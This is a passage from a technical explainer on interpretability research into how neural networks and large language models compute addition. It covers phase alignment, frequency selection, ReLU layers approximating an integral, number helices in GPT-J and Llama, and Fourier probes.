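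The equations also imply that α²β sin D stays constant, so sin D shrinks as the amplitudes grow. Suppose both amplitudes start at the same value and D starts at 90°. By the time β has doubled, α²β is 14 times its original value, so sin D has fallen from 1 to 1/14 and D is about 4°. The phases are therefore nearly aligned before the weights have grown much. In a simulation by He and colleagues with starting amplitudes of 0.02, the amplitudes stayed almost flat while the phases turned, then rose quickly from around step 4,000.

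Input phases that start out uniformly distributed stay that way, because training on all pairs treats every choice of zero alike and so doesn't favour any value of φ. He et al. prove this for the limit of infinitely many neurons. With a finite number, the phases are somewhat uneven by chance.

The theory simplifies training by assuming tiny starting weights, training on every input pair and, for its main results on alignment, only one frequency in each neuron at the start. Its squaring neurons are also difficult to train in practice, because neurons that start well aligned grow so much faster than the rest that a few of them dominate the output. ReLU networks train more reliably and their phases align in the same way, but alignment took about 8,000 steps, compared with 5,000 for squaring networks. The equations therefore predict which way the phases turn better than they predict how long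 this takes.

### Why each neuron ends up with one frequency

Random starting weights contain every frequency. With p = 23, each neuron starts with 11 waves in its input weights and 11 in its output weights. In the equations above, each frequency has its own amplitudes and phases, and no frequency affects another because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over a full set of p inputs.

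The frequencies still grow at very different speeds. Dividing dα/dt by α gives a relative growth rate of 2pβ cos D. A frequency therefore grows faster if it starts with a larger amplitude or a smaller misalignment. This rate increases as the frequency grows, so a small early lead soon becomes large. He et al. call this a lottery ticket mechanism and prove that if all frequencies start with equal amplitudes, the one with the smallest misalignment very probably comes to dominate the neuron.

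In one neuron that He and colleagues tracked, frequency 7 started with the smallest misalignment, and after about 1,000 steps its amplitude grew clearly larger than those of the other ten frequencies. When a frequency starts with D near 180°, its amplitude hardly grows, even if it starts large. The frequency with the most favorable starting conditions differs from neuron to neuron, so a wide network ends up with neurons at all 11 frequencies.

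### Phase alignment and delayed generalisation

Some networks answer all their training questions correctly long before they can answer new ones, a delay called grokking. He and colleagues used the misalignment to track grokking. They trained a network on 75% of the input pairs with strong weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. During training, they recorded |sin D| for each neuron's strongest frequency and averaged it over the neurons. Random phases would give an average of about 0.64, and perfect alignment would give 0.

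By about step 2,200, the network correctly answered all the training questions and about 70% of the test questions. The 70% came from symmetry, as He and colleagues explain. The network adds the input weights for x and y, so learning the answer for 3 and 7 also gives the answer for 7 and 3. It still failed on pairs that were not in the training data in either order.

The phases were already roughly aligned by then, so alignment alone doesn't explain generalisation. The neurons still contained waves at other frequencies, which helped the network fit the training pairs but gave wrong answers on other pairs. Over roughly the next 8,000 steps, weight decay removed most of these waves and test accuracy rose to about 95%. Accuracy then rose slowly toward 100% while |sin D| continued to fall.

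Because |sin D| is zero at 180° as well as at 0°, a neuron with D = 180° would count as perfectly aligned under this measure, even though it lowers the logit of the right answer. Using 1 − cos D would distinguish the two cases, which matters most early in training, before the phases have moved away from 180°.

### The order in which frequencies appear

The lottery ticket mechanism depends on random starting weights, but the data can also determine which frequencies a network learns first. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) studies squaring networks whose inputs are shifted copies of a template, a list of p numbers, instead of one-hot vectors. The template shifted by n positions represents the number n, and the network has to output the template shifted by x + y positions.

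They predict that the network learns the template's frequencies one at a time, starting with the largest Fourier coefficient. They estimate that the wait before each new frequency is inversely proportional to the cube of its coefficient, so a frequency with half the coefficient takes about eight times as long, other things being equal. To test the order, they trained a network with p = 20 and 18 neurons on a template made of three waves, with coefficients of 10 at frequency 1, 5 at frequency 3 and 2.5 at frequency 5. The network learned the frequencies in that order.

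A one-hot input is a template with a single 1, so all its nonzero frequencies have coefficients of the same size. The order in which frequencies are learned then depends on the random starting weights rather than the data, as in the networks of He and colleagues. Kunin and colleagues' prediction also applies only to two-layer networks with small starting weights, and they have not proved in general that their approximation matches real training.

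Their analysis gives a more general phase condition too. If the template's wave at a given frequency has phase s, a fully aligned neuron satisfies

φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃ + s

For one-hot inputs, s = 0. With other inputs, a perfectly aligned neuron with shared input weights has ψ = 2φ − s, so a researcher who checks only whether ψ = 2φ would wrongly conclude that its phases are misaligned.

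## How do ReLU neurons with different phases add up to one answer?

A squaring neuron doubles an angle exactly, but a ReLU only sets the negative half of a wave to zero. Yip and colleagues worked out how a layer of ReLU neurons still produces nearly the same result. In their account, the MLP layer approximates the area under a curve, and each neuron contributes one rectangle. Earlier studies had described the waves entering and leaving the layer, but checked the step between them only by running the network on every input.

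### From a sum to an integral

The account concerns transformers with constant attention, which use the pizza algorithm. It takes four steps:

1. Write each neuron's weights in polar form. Apart from scale, a neuron with input phase φ has the preactivation cos(ω(a − b)/2) · cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ). Its output weight for the answer c is cos(ωc + 2φ), because the output phase is twice the input phase.
2. Group the neurons by frequency. The main network has four groups, at frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, with about 128 neurons each on average.
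3. Move the size of cos(ω(a − b)/2) outside the ReLU. This is allowed because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. The sign of the cosine, σ, stays inside.
4. Sort the neurons in each group by phase.

The group's contribution to the logit for c is then |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| times the sum

Σ w_i · ReLU[σ cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ_i)] · cos(ωc + 2φ_i)

where w_i is the product of the neuron's input and output amplitudes. If the phases cover the whole circle, the sum is close to a multiple of an integral with an exact value:

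∫ ReLU[cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(ω(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π

Yip and colleagues write k for what is ω here. Multiplying the right side by |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| gives the pizza's logit.

### Where the two thirds comes from

Let u = ω(a + b)/2 + φ and D = ω(a + b − c). Then ωc + 2φ = 2u − D, and the integral becomes

∫ ReLU(cos u) · cos(2u − D) du

over one full turn. The clipped wave is a sum of ordinary waves:

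ReLU(cos u) = 1/π + (1/2) cos u + (2/3π) cos 2u − (2/15π) cos 4u + …

The product of two waves with different frequencies integrates to zero over a full cycle. Only the second harmonic, the cos 2u term, has the same frequency as cos(2u − D), so the integral equals π · (2/(3π)) · cos D = (2/3) cos D.

The coefficient of the second harmonic comes from the half turn on which the cosine is positive:

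∫ cos u cos 2u du = ½ ∫ (cos u + cos 3u) du = ½ (2 − 2/3) = 2/3, with u running from −π/2 to π/2

Clipping the wave therefore creates a weaker wave at twice the angle, called the second harmonic, which the output weights select. A negative sign σ shifts the clipped wave by half a turn in u. That is a full turn in 2u, so the second harmonic is unchanged.

### One rectangle per neuron

Five neurons are enough for a small example. Suppose they have frequency 1 on the 12-hour clock, equal amplitudes and input phases 72° apart. Each rectangle is then 72° wide, or 1.257 radians. Its height is the neuron's output times its output weight. For five plus nine, the rectangles for the right answer, two o'clock, are as follows, leaving out the shared factor |cos(ω(a − b)/2)|:

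| Input phase | Output after ReLU | Output weight for 2 | Area of rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 72° | 0.21 | −0.91 | −0.24 |
| 144° | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
| 216° | 0.41 | −0.67 | −0.34 |
| 288° | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

The areas add up to 0.642, and the integral is 0.667. The totals for one and three o'clock are 0.563 and 0.549, so two o'clock has the highest total.

In a trained network, the rectangles have different widths because the amplitudes differ. Yip and colleagues rescale the weights w_i to add up to 2π, a full turn, and lay the rectangles side by side in order of phase. *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, an earlier version of the work, contrasts this with the view of neurons as mere on-off switches. Each neuron in this layer does switch on and off, but its output has a useful meaning only as part of the total area.

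### Checking the integral without running every input

Yip and colleagues evaluated the sum on every input and found that it differs from the integral by only 3% to 5% of the integral's average size. This check doesn't explain why the error is small, so they also derived an upper limit on the error from the weights alone.

They split the ReLU into two halves, ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The linear half contains no second harmonic and integrates to zero, so the bound covers only the absolute half. Its curve is

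h(φ) = |cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)| · cos(ωc + 2φ)

The slope of h is never steeper than 2, whatever a, b and c are, so at a distance x from the phase φ_i, the curve differs from the height of neuron i's rectangle by at most 2x. Adding up these maximum differences over all rectangles gives an error bound that holds for every input. A second term in the bound accounts for neurons whose output phase isn't exactly twice their input phase.

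| Frequency | Actual relative error | Bound on relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The computation needed for the bound grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Running the layer on all 59² = 3,481 input pairs takes far more, and the gap widens as p grows.

A bound of 1 on the relative error would be useless, because predicting that the neurons always add up to zero also has a relative error of 1. A bound below 1 shows that the integral describes something real about the layer's weights on every input. The saving in computation also has to come from the explanation, since there is no such shortcut for an arbitrary set of weights, and in this sense the integral compresses the layer.

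The test comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. Running every input took about 2⁴⁷ operations and gave the true average accuracy, 99.9%. A proof that used part of the paper's explanation of the models took about 2²⁵ operations and guaranteed 95%, and one that used more of it took 2²¹ and guaranteed 70%. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the method is appealing because it grades an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

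Such proofs assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues found that worst-case errors can accumulate quickly even when the real errors are small. The bound for the integral assumes that the curve has its steepest slope everywhere and that errors never cancel, but an overestimate on one side of a phase often cancels an underestimate on the other. Errors from crowded and sparse stretches of the circle also partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues found no efficient way to calculate by how much. Even 128 evenly spaced neurons of equal width would get a bound of about 0.18, although their real error would be practically zero.

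The bound also doesn't prove that the network adds correctly. It omits the linear half of the ReLU, the biases, the weaker frequencies and the path that bypasses the MLP layer, and an error of 70% could easily change which answer the network outputs. The small measured errors are better evidence that the layer approximates the integral, while the bound shows that the explanation helps to check that approximation.

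### How many networks fit

The grouping works fully in only 100 of Yip and colleagues' 151 networks, those in which every neuron's input and output frequencies match. Another 27 networks have fewer than ten mismatched neurons out of 512, and the remaining 24 have ten or more.

The error calculations cover only the 100 networks without mismatches, which had 358 frequency groups. In 295 of these groups (82%), all the measured errors were below 0.1. For these groups, the median bound on the integration error was 47% of the error from predicting zero, and 99% of the bounds were below that baseline. The integral therefore describes most frequency groups in about two thirds of the networks. The other third may compute something similar, but the error calculations don't include them.

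### Why the even half of the activation matters

The derivation requires only that the ReLU, when applied to cos u, produce a second harmonic, which is a term in cos 2u. An odd function, one with f(−x) = −f(x), can't produce this term, because moving u by half a turn reverses the sign of cos u and therefore of f(cos u), but leaves cos 2u unchanged. An even function, one with f(−x) = f(x), usually does produce it.

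He and colleagues tested this on their network with p = 23, where random guessing is right about 4.3% of the time. They trained it with the ReLU, then replaced the ReLU with other activation functions without changing any weights. The second column below gives the coefficient of cos 2u in each function's output when the preactivation is cos u.

| Activation after training | Second harmonic | Accuracy | Loss |
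|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.21 | 1.000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Absolute value | 0.42 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| x² | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| x⁴ | 0.50 | 1.000 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| x⁸ | 0.44 | 1.000 | 0.051 |
| eˣ | 0.27 | 1.000 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| x | 0 | 0.041 | 4.246 |
| x³ | 0 | 0.036 | 3.891 |

The failure of x is unsurprising, because without a nonlinear step the network can only add a fixed list for one input to a fixed list for the other. The failure of x³ is more informative, because x³ is nonlinear and the network still does no better than chance, as the polar reading predicts. The higher loss for x⁸ also makes sense, since x⁸ raises the factor cos(ω(a − b)/2) to the eighth power. This shrinks a factor of 0.5 to 0.004, so the signal nearly vanishes for many input pairs.

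The rule applies to weights that a network learned with the ReLU. Networks trained from the start with an odd function can learn a different solution. Swaroop trained networks with tanh, which is odd, and they reached 99.6% accuracy. Their output phases equalled the sum of the two input phases in some neurons and differed from it by 180° in others. Swaroop left the cause open, but biases could explain the difference, because adding a constant to the input of tanh gives it an even part whose sign depends on the sign of the constant.

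### The weak second wave

The integral predicts logits that follow the pizza formula, which includes the factor |cos(ω(a − b)/2)|. But when Yip and colleagues fitted the main network's logits, the pizza formula explained 86% of the variance, while the clock formula, which lacks this factor, explained 98%. A network with constant attention, built like the original pizza networks, had logits closer to the clock formula.

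Splitting the ReLU showed where the difference came from. For the absolute half alone, the pizza formula explained 99% and the clock formula 85%. The linear half therefore had to supply the correction, although it should have added up to zero. (An appendix to the paper prints the two integrals the wrong way round, giving 2/3 for the linear half and zero for the absolute half.)

The linear half adds up to zero only if each neuron's input weights are a single pure wave. But the weights also contain a weak wave at twice the main frequency, with phase 2φ + π. Zhong and colleagues had already noticed circles at twice the frequency in their networks' embeddings. Across the networks of Yip and colleagues, the second-strongest wave was at twice the main frequency in about 84% of neurons.

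Suppose the weak wave has amplitude β, compared with 1 for the main wave. The extra half turn in its phase reverses its sign, so the input weights contain −β cos(2ωn + 2φ). Averaging over the two inputs gives

−β cos(ω(a − b)) · cos(ω(a + b) + 2φ)

The linear half of the ReLU passes on half of this. It already has the doubled angle that the output weights select, so it needs no clipping. Multiplying by cos(ωc + 2φ) and integrating over φ gives

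−(πβ/2) · cos(ω(a − b)) · cos(ω(a + b − c))

Yip and colleagues get the same expression by putting the weak wave through a separate ReLU. A real neuron applies one ReLU to the sum of both waves, which also slightly changes the absolute-value half.

The correction helps most where the pizza is weakest. When cos(ω(a − b)/2) is near zero, the two inputs are almost opposite each other on the circle, and cos(ω(a − b)) is near −1. The extra half turn adds a second minus sign that cancels this one, so the weak wave raises the logit of the right answer. Without the half turn, the weak wave would lower that logit when the main signal is too weak to make up for it.

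The table gives the factor that multiplies cos(ω(a + b − c)), calculated from the full integral with β = 0.1. The smallest value in the first column, 0.027, is the minimum for p = 59.

| Size of cos(ω(a − b)/2) | Factor without the weak wave | Factor with the weak wave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 0.75 | 0.500 | 0.480 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.407 |
| 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.278 |
| 0.027 | 0.018 | 0.157 |

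The weak wave has only 1% of the main wave's variance, but it makes the smallest factor almost nine times as large. It also lowers the largest factor, so the logits depend much less on the difference between the inputs. In this example, the clock formula would explain about 93% of the variance in the logits, compared with 81% without the weak wave.

Using neurons with separate input phases for a and b is another way to avoid the problem. Swaroop calculated that if both phases are random, one ReLU neuron contributes (4/3π²) cos(ω(a + b − c)) on average. Averaging over the difference between the two phases replaces the input-dependent factor with its mean. However, many neurons then have to cover two angles instead of one. For addition modulo 97, networks that Swaroop built from cosines with random phases were right 75% of the time with 128 ReLU neurons, 98% with 256 and 99.99% with 512.

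### When a small wave can be left out

In Yip and colleagues' main network, one frequency explains nearly all the variance of most preactivations, but treating the rest as noise removes the wave that makes the logits resemble the clock's. Measuring accuracy wouldn't catch this mistake, because the network would still work with the absolute-value half of the ReLU alone. The main effect would be a smaller lead for the right answer on difficult input pairs.

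Other small waves matter less than their size suggests. In the nearly square input weights of Swaroop's wide ReLU networks, the wave at three times the main frequency has 22% of the main amplitude, more than twice the β in the example above. Yet networks rebuilt from pure cosines scored 99.96%, and the originals scored 99.98%. The shape mattered more when Swaroop rebuilt networks that had only just memorised their training data. The rebuilt versions scored 81% with cosine input weights and 85% with square waves.

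A cut-off based on variance can't separate these cases. The phase of the weak wave was a better clue, because random noise would not follow 2φ + π across neurons. A researcher can test such a wave by removing it and comparing the logits before and after, especially on input pairs where the main wave gives almost no signal.

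## Do language models add numbers by their phases?

A language model learns addition from ordinary text, where sums don't wrap around and no modulus sets the periods, but periodic features still appear when it adds. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a model with 48 layers, to add numbers up to 260. It got 99.74% of new sums right. They converted the output of each attention and MLP layer into logits for the possible answers, took the Fourier transform of those logits, and found strong peaks at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

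Removing the slow waves from the MLP layers' outputs reduced accuracy to 35.9%, and the wrong answers were off by 10, 50 or 100. Removing the fast waves from the attention layers' outputs reduced accuracy to 78.4%, with errors smaller than 6. The model therefore uses the slow waves to approximate the answer and the fast waves to determine its last digit.

The waves come from pre-training. The same model trained on addition alone had no such peaks and reached 94.4% accuracy. A smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch reached 54%, but 100% when Zhou and colleagues gave it number embeddings from a pre-trained model.

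Zhou and colleagues remark that a model can align a wave's peak with the right answer by adjusting the wave's cosine and sine coefficients, which amounts to setting its phase. Their filtering experiments don't test this, because removing a wave removes both its amplitude and its phase.

### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark turned the peaks into a formula for the residual stream at the token of a number a:

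h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

The periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and C is a matrix with one fitted column for each of the nine terms. A circle combined with a line gives a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the combination of four circles and one line used here a generalised helix.

The number 47 thus becomes four angles and a position on a line. If a model adds by phases, it should get the angles of 47 + 38 by adding the angles of 47 and 38:

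| Part of the helix | 47 | 38 | Total | 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 180° |
| Period 5 | 144° | 216° | 360°, or 0° | 0° |
| Period 10 | 252° | 288° | 540°, or 180° | 180° |
| Period 100 | 169.2° | 136.8° | 306° | 306° |
| Line | 47 | 38 | 85 | 85 |

This method doesn't carry a 1 from the units to the tens. Each circle represents the sum's remainder after division by that circle's period, so the circle of period 100 represents the whole sum if it is below 100. Since 15 and 115 fall at the same point on that circle, larger sums also need the line or a wave with a longer period. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found many neurons whose effect on the answers had a period of about 200.

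Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that a model uses circles as well as a line because circles protect against small errors. They fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of numbers with an R² of 0.997, added positions along it and took the nearest number as the answer. This method was right for less than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself was right for more than 80%. A small error on the line gives a neighbouring number, but neighbouring numbers are 36° apart on the circle of period 10.

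### Putting the fitted helix into the model

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. They then ran the substitution test described earlier. The table shows how far each kind of replacement raised the logit of the new answer in GPT-J, at the layer where it worked best:

| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
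|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the real activation's effect, while nine principal components recovered 73%. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. When fitted to only 80% of the numbers, the helix still beat the principal components on the other 20%. Deleting the helix directions from the residual stream did about as much damage as deleting the whole activation. On the number tokens of Pythia and Llama, the helix also beat the alternatives for most choices of how many terms to use.

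Leaving out the line made the results slightly worse, by 0.38 for addition. The model may still use the size of the numbers, because the circle of period 100 also separates small numbers from large ones.

Principal components did best on division, multiplication and the small equation, so GPT-J's representations of numbers contain something useful that the helix doesn't capture. On division, even the polynomial did as well as the helix, which makes sense if a fifth of a number, rounded down, depends more on the number's size than on its last digit.

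### From two helices to one

If GPT-J adds by phases, the angles of the sum should appear at the last token, where the model produces the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a nine-term helix for a + b could replace the activation there. At some layers, the helix did better than 27 principal components.

Out of 448 attention heads, 20 accounted for more than 80% of the heads' combined effect. Eleven of these mostly move the helices of a and b to the last token, five pass the helix of a + b to the output, and four do some of both. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix of a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits.

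To see what the MLP layers work with, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the preactivation of individual neurons:

N(a, b) = Σ c_t · t + Σ c_{T,t} · cos(2π(t − d_{T,t})/T)

Here t stands for a, b and a + b in turn, and T runs over the four periods. Each c in the second sum is an amplitude. Each d is an offset, which can be fractional, and corresponds to a phase of −2πd/T. For example, a term in b with period 10, c = 2 and d = 3 adds 2 to the preactivation when b is 3, 13 or 23, and subtracts 2 when b is 8 or 18. Its phase is −108°, whereas the same offset at period 100 gives a phase of −10.8°.

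They applied the formula to the 4,587 neurons with the largest estimated effect, about 1% of the total. With every other neuron held at its average, GPT-J still answered 80% of the questions. Replacing the real preactivations with the fitted ones preserved about 75% of the real neurons' performance. That is a good result for a formula with 27 numbers per neuron, given that each neuron has 10,000 possible inputs. A natural next test would be to keep every amplitude and scramble the offsets. If the model then failed, that would show that the phases matter, not just the choice of periods.

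The addition itself is the weakest part of the account. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the process the clock algorithm and conjecture that GPT-J uses the formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum, but they couldn't isolate this step. A helix for a + b at the end doesn't show that the model uses the clock algorithm, because pizza networks also end with waves in a + b. In small networks, the clock and pizza algorithms differ in how the result depends on a − b, but the neuron formula has no term in a − b.

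In Llama, the helix for a + b was also a weaker substitute for the activation at the last token, even though the helix for a single number worked well. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama may use other methods as well, perhaps because its MLP layers have a different design.

GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with addition on a helix but don't prove it. Among its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high. Suppose a candidate answer's score is the sum, over the helix's four circles, of the cosine of its angle from the right answer. The right answer scores 4, an answer off by ten scores 3.81 and an answer off by one scores only 1.12. This scoring would make errors of ten more likely than errors of one. But any method that works out the last digit separately from the tens would also tend to make errors of ten.

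Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant evidence that the model forgets to carry when its answer is ten too low. In those cases, the units digits of a and b were not significantly more likely to add up to ten or more. They suspect that the error arises when the model turns the helix into logits.

### Many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, give a rival account of the same kinds of model. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, and conclude that these models do arithmetic with many separate neurons rather than a single algorithm. Each neuron applies a simple rule, or heuristic, and adds a little to the logits of suitable answers. One neuron is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. For 226 − 68, it raises the logits of 158 and many other numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to an even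 first number or to a particular remainder, and the right answer is the only one whose logit most of them raise.

In Llama-3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for good performance on each of the four operations. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to at least one type of rule. The match was fairly loose. A neuron qualified if the inputs that activated it most overlapped by more than 60% with the inputs the rule covered, and the researchers chose the rule types by looking at the neurons.

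They then switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from about 95% on questions to which the rule applied, and by less on other questions. Wrong answers came from the matching neurons giving the right answer less total support, not from a lack of matching rules.

Much of this agrees with the helix, because applying a threshold to a wave can produce a rule. For example, a neuron with the preactivation cos(36° × (n − 5)) − 0.9 is active after a ReLU only when n ends in 5, because the cosine is 1 for those numbers and at most 0.81 for all others. A researcher could correctly describe this neuron either as a rule about the last digit or as a wave with period 10 and a phase of −180°.

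The range from 150 to 180 is harder to describe this way. A very slow wave with a high threshold would fit it, but calling that neuron periodic explains nothing. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features for addition but object that these are only part of the mechanism. The helix's failures in multiplication and division support this objection.

The main disagreement is about whether the neurons work together. In a phase account, neurons with the same period but different phases jointly produce one angle, much as they do in the small networks, whereas in the heuristics account each neuron contributes to the answer independently. Switching neurons off doesn't distinguish the two accounts, because both predict that a neuron matters most on the inputs where it is most active. Looking at the directions in which the neurons write is more useful.

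### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama

Feucht and colleagues picked out 28 neurons in MLP layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of that layer, because these neurons write strongly into the subspace that holds the sum. Setting all 28 to zero cut accuracy on addition from 94.6% to 24.1%. Setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero left accuracy at 86.4%.

The neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Neurons in each group respond periodically to the sum, at the group's period, and write into the plane for that period. For a question that requires 18 + 4, Feucht and colleagues drew each neuron's output as an arrow in its plane, with a length set by its activation. At periods 5, 10 and 20, the sum of the arrows pointed roughly toward the angle for 22, which is 144°, 72° and 36° respectively. Together, the neurons in a group produce a phase, although each looks like a heuristic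 on its own.

Llama's MLP design may also provide the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find in GPT-J. Each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth function similar to the ReLU, and multiplies the results. If we ignore that nonlinearity, and one sum is a wave in a and the other a wave in b, their product contains the wave in a + b that the clock method uses. It also contains a wave in a − b, which neurons with different phases could cancel. On questions about the time of day, 17 of the 28 neurons followed this pattern, with one sum responding mainly to the starting hour and the other to the number of hours added. On plain addition problems such as 18 + 4, none did. Both weighted sums responded to both numbers, so it remains uncertain how the model combines two phases into one in ordinary addition.

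Feucht and colleagues also reversed the sign of all 28 activations, and accuracy fell to 3.0%, far lower than when they removed the activations. In polar terms, the reversal rotates the neurons' contribution by 180° in every plane, which is a shift of 5 at period 10, 2.5 at period 5 and 50 at period 100. No single shift in the answer matches all three, so a polar reading predicts errors but not any particular wrong answer. The heuristics account also predicts errors, because neurons that made the right answer more likely now make it less likely.

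### Probes made of waves

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, looked for waves in a wider range of models and texts. They built a probe that reads a number from 0 to 999 out of an activation x. Its score for the candidate r is

score(r) = Σ z_i · A_i sin(f_i r + φ_i)

where each z_i is a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Training sets those weights together with the amplitude A_i, the frequency f_i and the phase φ_i of every wave. The usual probe has 100 waves.

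They applied the probe to six models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families, using numbers in natural text, such as quantities in recipes and medical measurements. They tested it only on numbers that were not in its training data. It identified more than 90% of them in most of the middle layers and was least accurate in the first and last layers. Probes trained on natural text also worked on arithmetic questions, but probes trained on arithmetic questions did poorly on natural text.

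These probes show that waves describe well how models arrange numbers, but the phases of those waves are easy to misread. The phase φ_i is a setting of the probe, since it is the same for every number. The angle of a particular number appears only in the relation between two or more of the z_i. The score peaks at n only if the probe includes both a cosine and a sine of the same frequency f, and the activation provides their weights, cos(fn) and sin(fn).

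Štefánik and colleagues also compared the number embeddings of eight models and found that the 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all of them. They chose 63 because it was the largest cut-off with complete agreement. The frequencies matched much less closely in the embeddings of other word pieces. Models with the same frequencies can still have different phases, so two models could use the same periods but place the digits around the circle in different orders.

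A model doesn't necessarily use a number that a probe can read from its activations. In one test of division, the model answered only 5.9% of problems correctly, but a sinusoidal probe recovered the correct answer from at least one layer for 94.4% of the problems the model got wrong. The model may have computed the quotient and then failed to output it, or the probe may have learned to work out part of the quotient from the two inputs.

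To test whether a model uses the information their probe reads, Štefánik and colleagues blended activations that led to errors with vectors that the probe reads as the right answer. With the best blend for each layer, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors. It isn't a practical fix, because the researcher has to know the right answer in advance. Blending also changes the entire activation, not just an angle, so the experiment shows that the probe's directions influence the output but doesn't show what phase does within them.

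### Editing the phase itself

Feucht and colleagues come closest to a test of phase. They trained a cosine probe and a sine probe for each period on ordinary sums, then used them to write a new sum n′ into the last token at layer 18. For each period T, they measured the pair's distance r from the centre and replaced the pair with

10r · (cos(2πn′/T), sin(2πn′/T))

This replaces the old angle with the one the polar formula gives for n′. The experiment on sums of small numbers used six periods and targets from 0 to 23. Averaged over all the questions, the model's probabilities moved to the intended answer. The probes also worked on questions about times, weekdays and months, which they had not been trained on.

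The weak point is that Feucht and colleagues needed the factor of ten mentioned earlier to make the edit effective. Results for individual questions were also noisy. On the calendar questions, the edit worked for most targets when the original question was "seven months after January" but largely failed for "three months after January". They infer that editing these waves alone may not override the rest of the computation. One possible reason is that the edit does not change any copy of the old sum on the line.

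*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) uses a different kind of rotation. It edits single digits of three-digit sums in Llama-3-8B. To change 423 to 453, for example, Yan subtracts a direction for the tens digit 2 and adds one for 5. Directions learned from answers with one hundreds digit mostly failed on answers with another. Applying a fitted rotation made them work again, but random rotations didn't help.

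Yan's rotation converts a whole set of digit directions from one context to another, so it doesn't turn the phase of a number. The directions could change because the numbers lie on a circle with a long period. If the period is 1,000, the direction in which adding ten moves the point turns by 36° with every additional hundred. Many other curved arrangements would have a similar effect, and Yan's method doesn't assume a circle.

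Most of the causal evidence concerns the subspace. Filtering out frequencies, deleting the helix and silencing neurons all show that certain directions matter for addition. The substituted helix is stronger evidence because it correctly places numbers that were left out of the fit. However, its control with shuffled numbers does not isolate the effect of phase, since shuffling destroys the periods as well as the order around each circle. A stricter control would swap the labels of all numbers ending in 3 with those of all numbers ending in 7, which keeps the period of 10 but makes the phases wrong.

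The rotation test described earlier would examine phase more directly, because it keeps each sine and cosine pair at its natural distance from the centre. To add 3 to a sum, a researcher would turn the pairs by 180° at period 2, 216° at period 5, 108° at period 10 and 10.8° at period 100, and move the point three steps along the line. If the model adds by phases, its answer to 47 + 38 should change from 85 to 88.

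## Can circles and Fourier peaks appear without being used in a computation?

Circles and Fourier peaks can appear without being used in a computation. Training on ordinary text can arrange the vectors for the months in a circle, even in a model that does no arithmetic. A set of vectors can have a strong Fourier peak but no readable phase, and a language model can represent the months in a clean circle but add by another method. A plot of a circle or a peak in a spectrum is therefore weak evidence for a polar reading. Structure learned from text can still be used in a computation, though, and interventions can show whether it is.

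### Circles from word statistics

Names of nearby months tend to appear in the same passages. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months occur together in English Wikipedia depends mainly on the gap between them, not on which months they are. They score each pair of words i and j by

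M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

where P_ij is the probability of finding the two words close together, and P_i P_j is what it would be if the words were unrelated. The score is 0 for words that occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 for words that do so three times as often.

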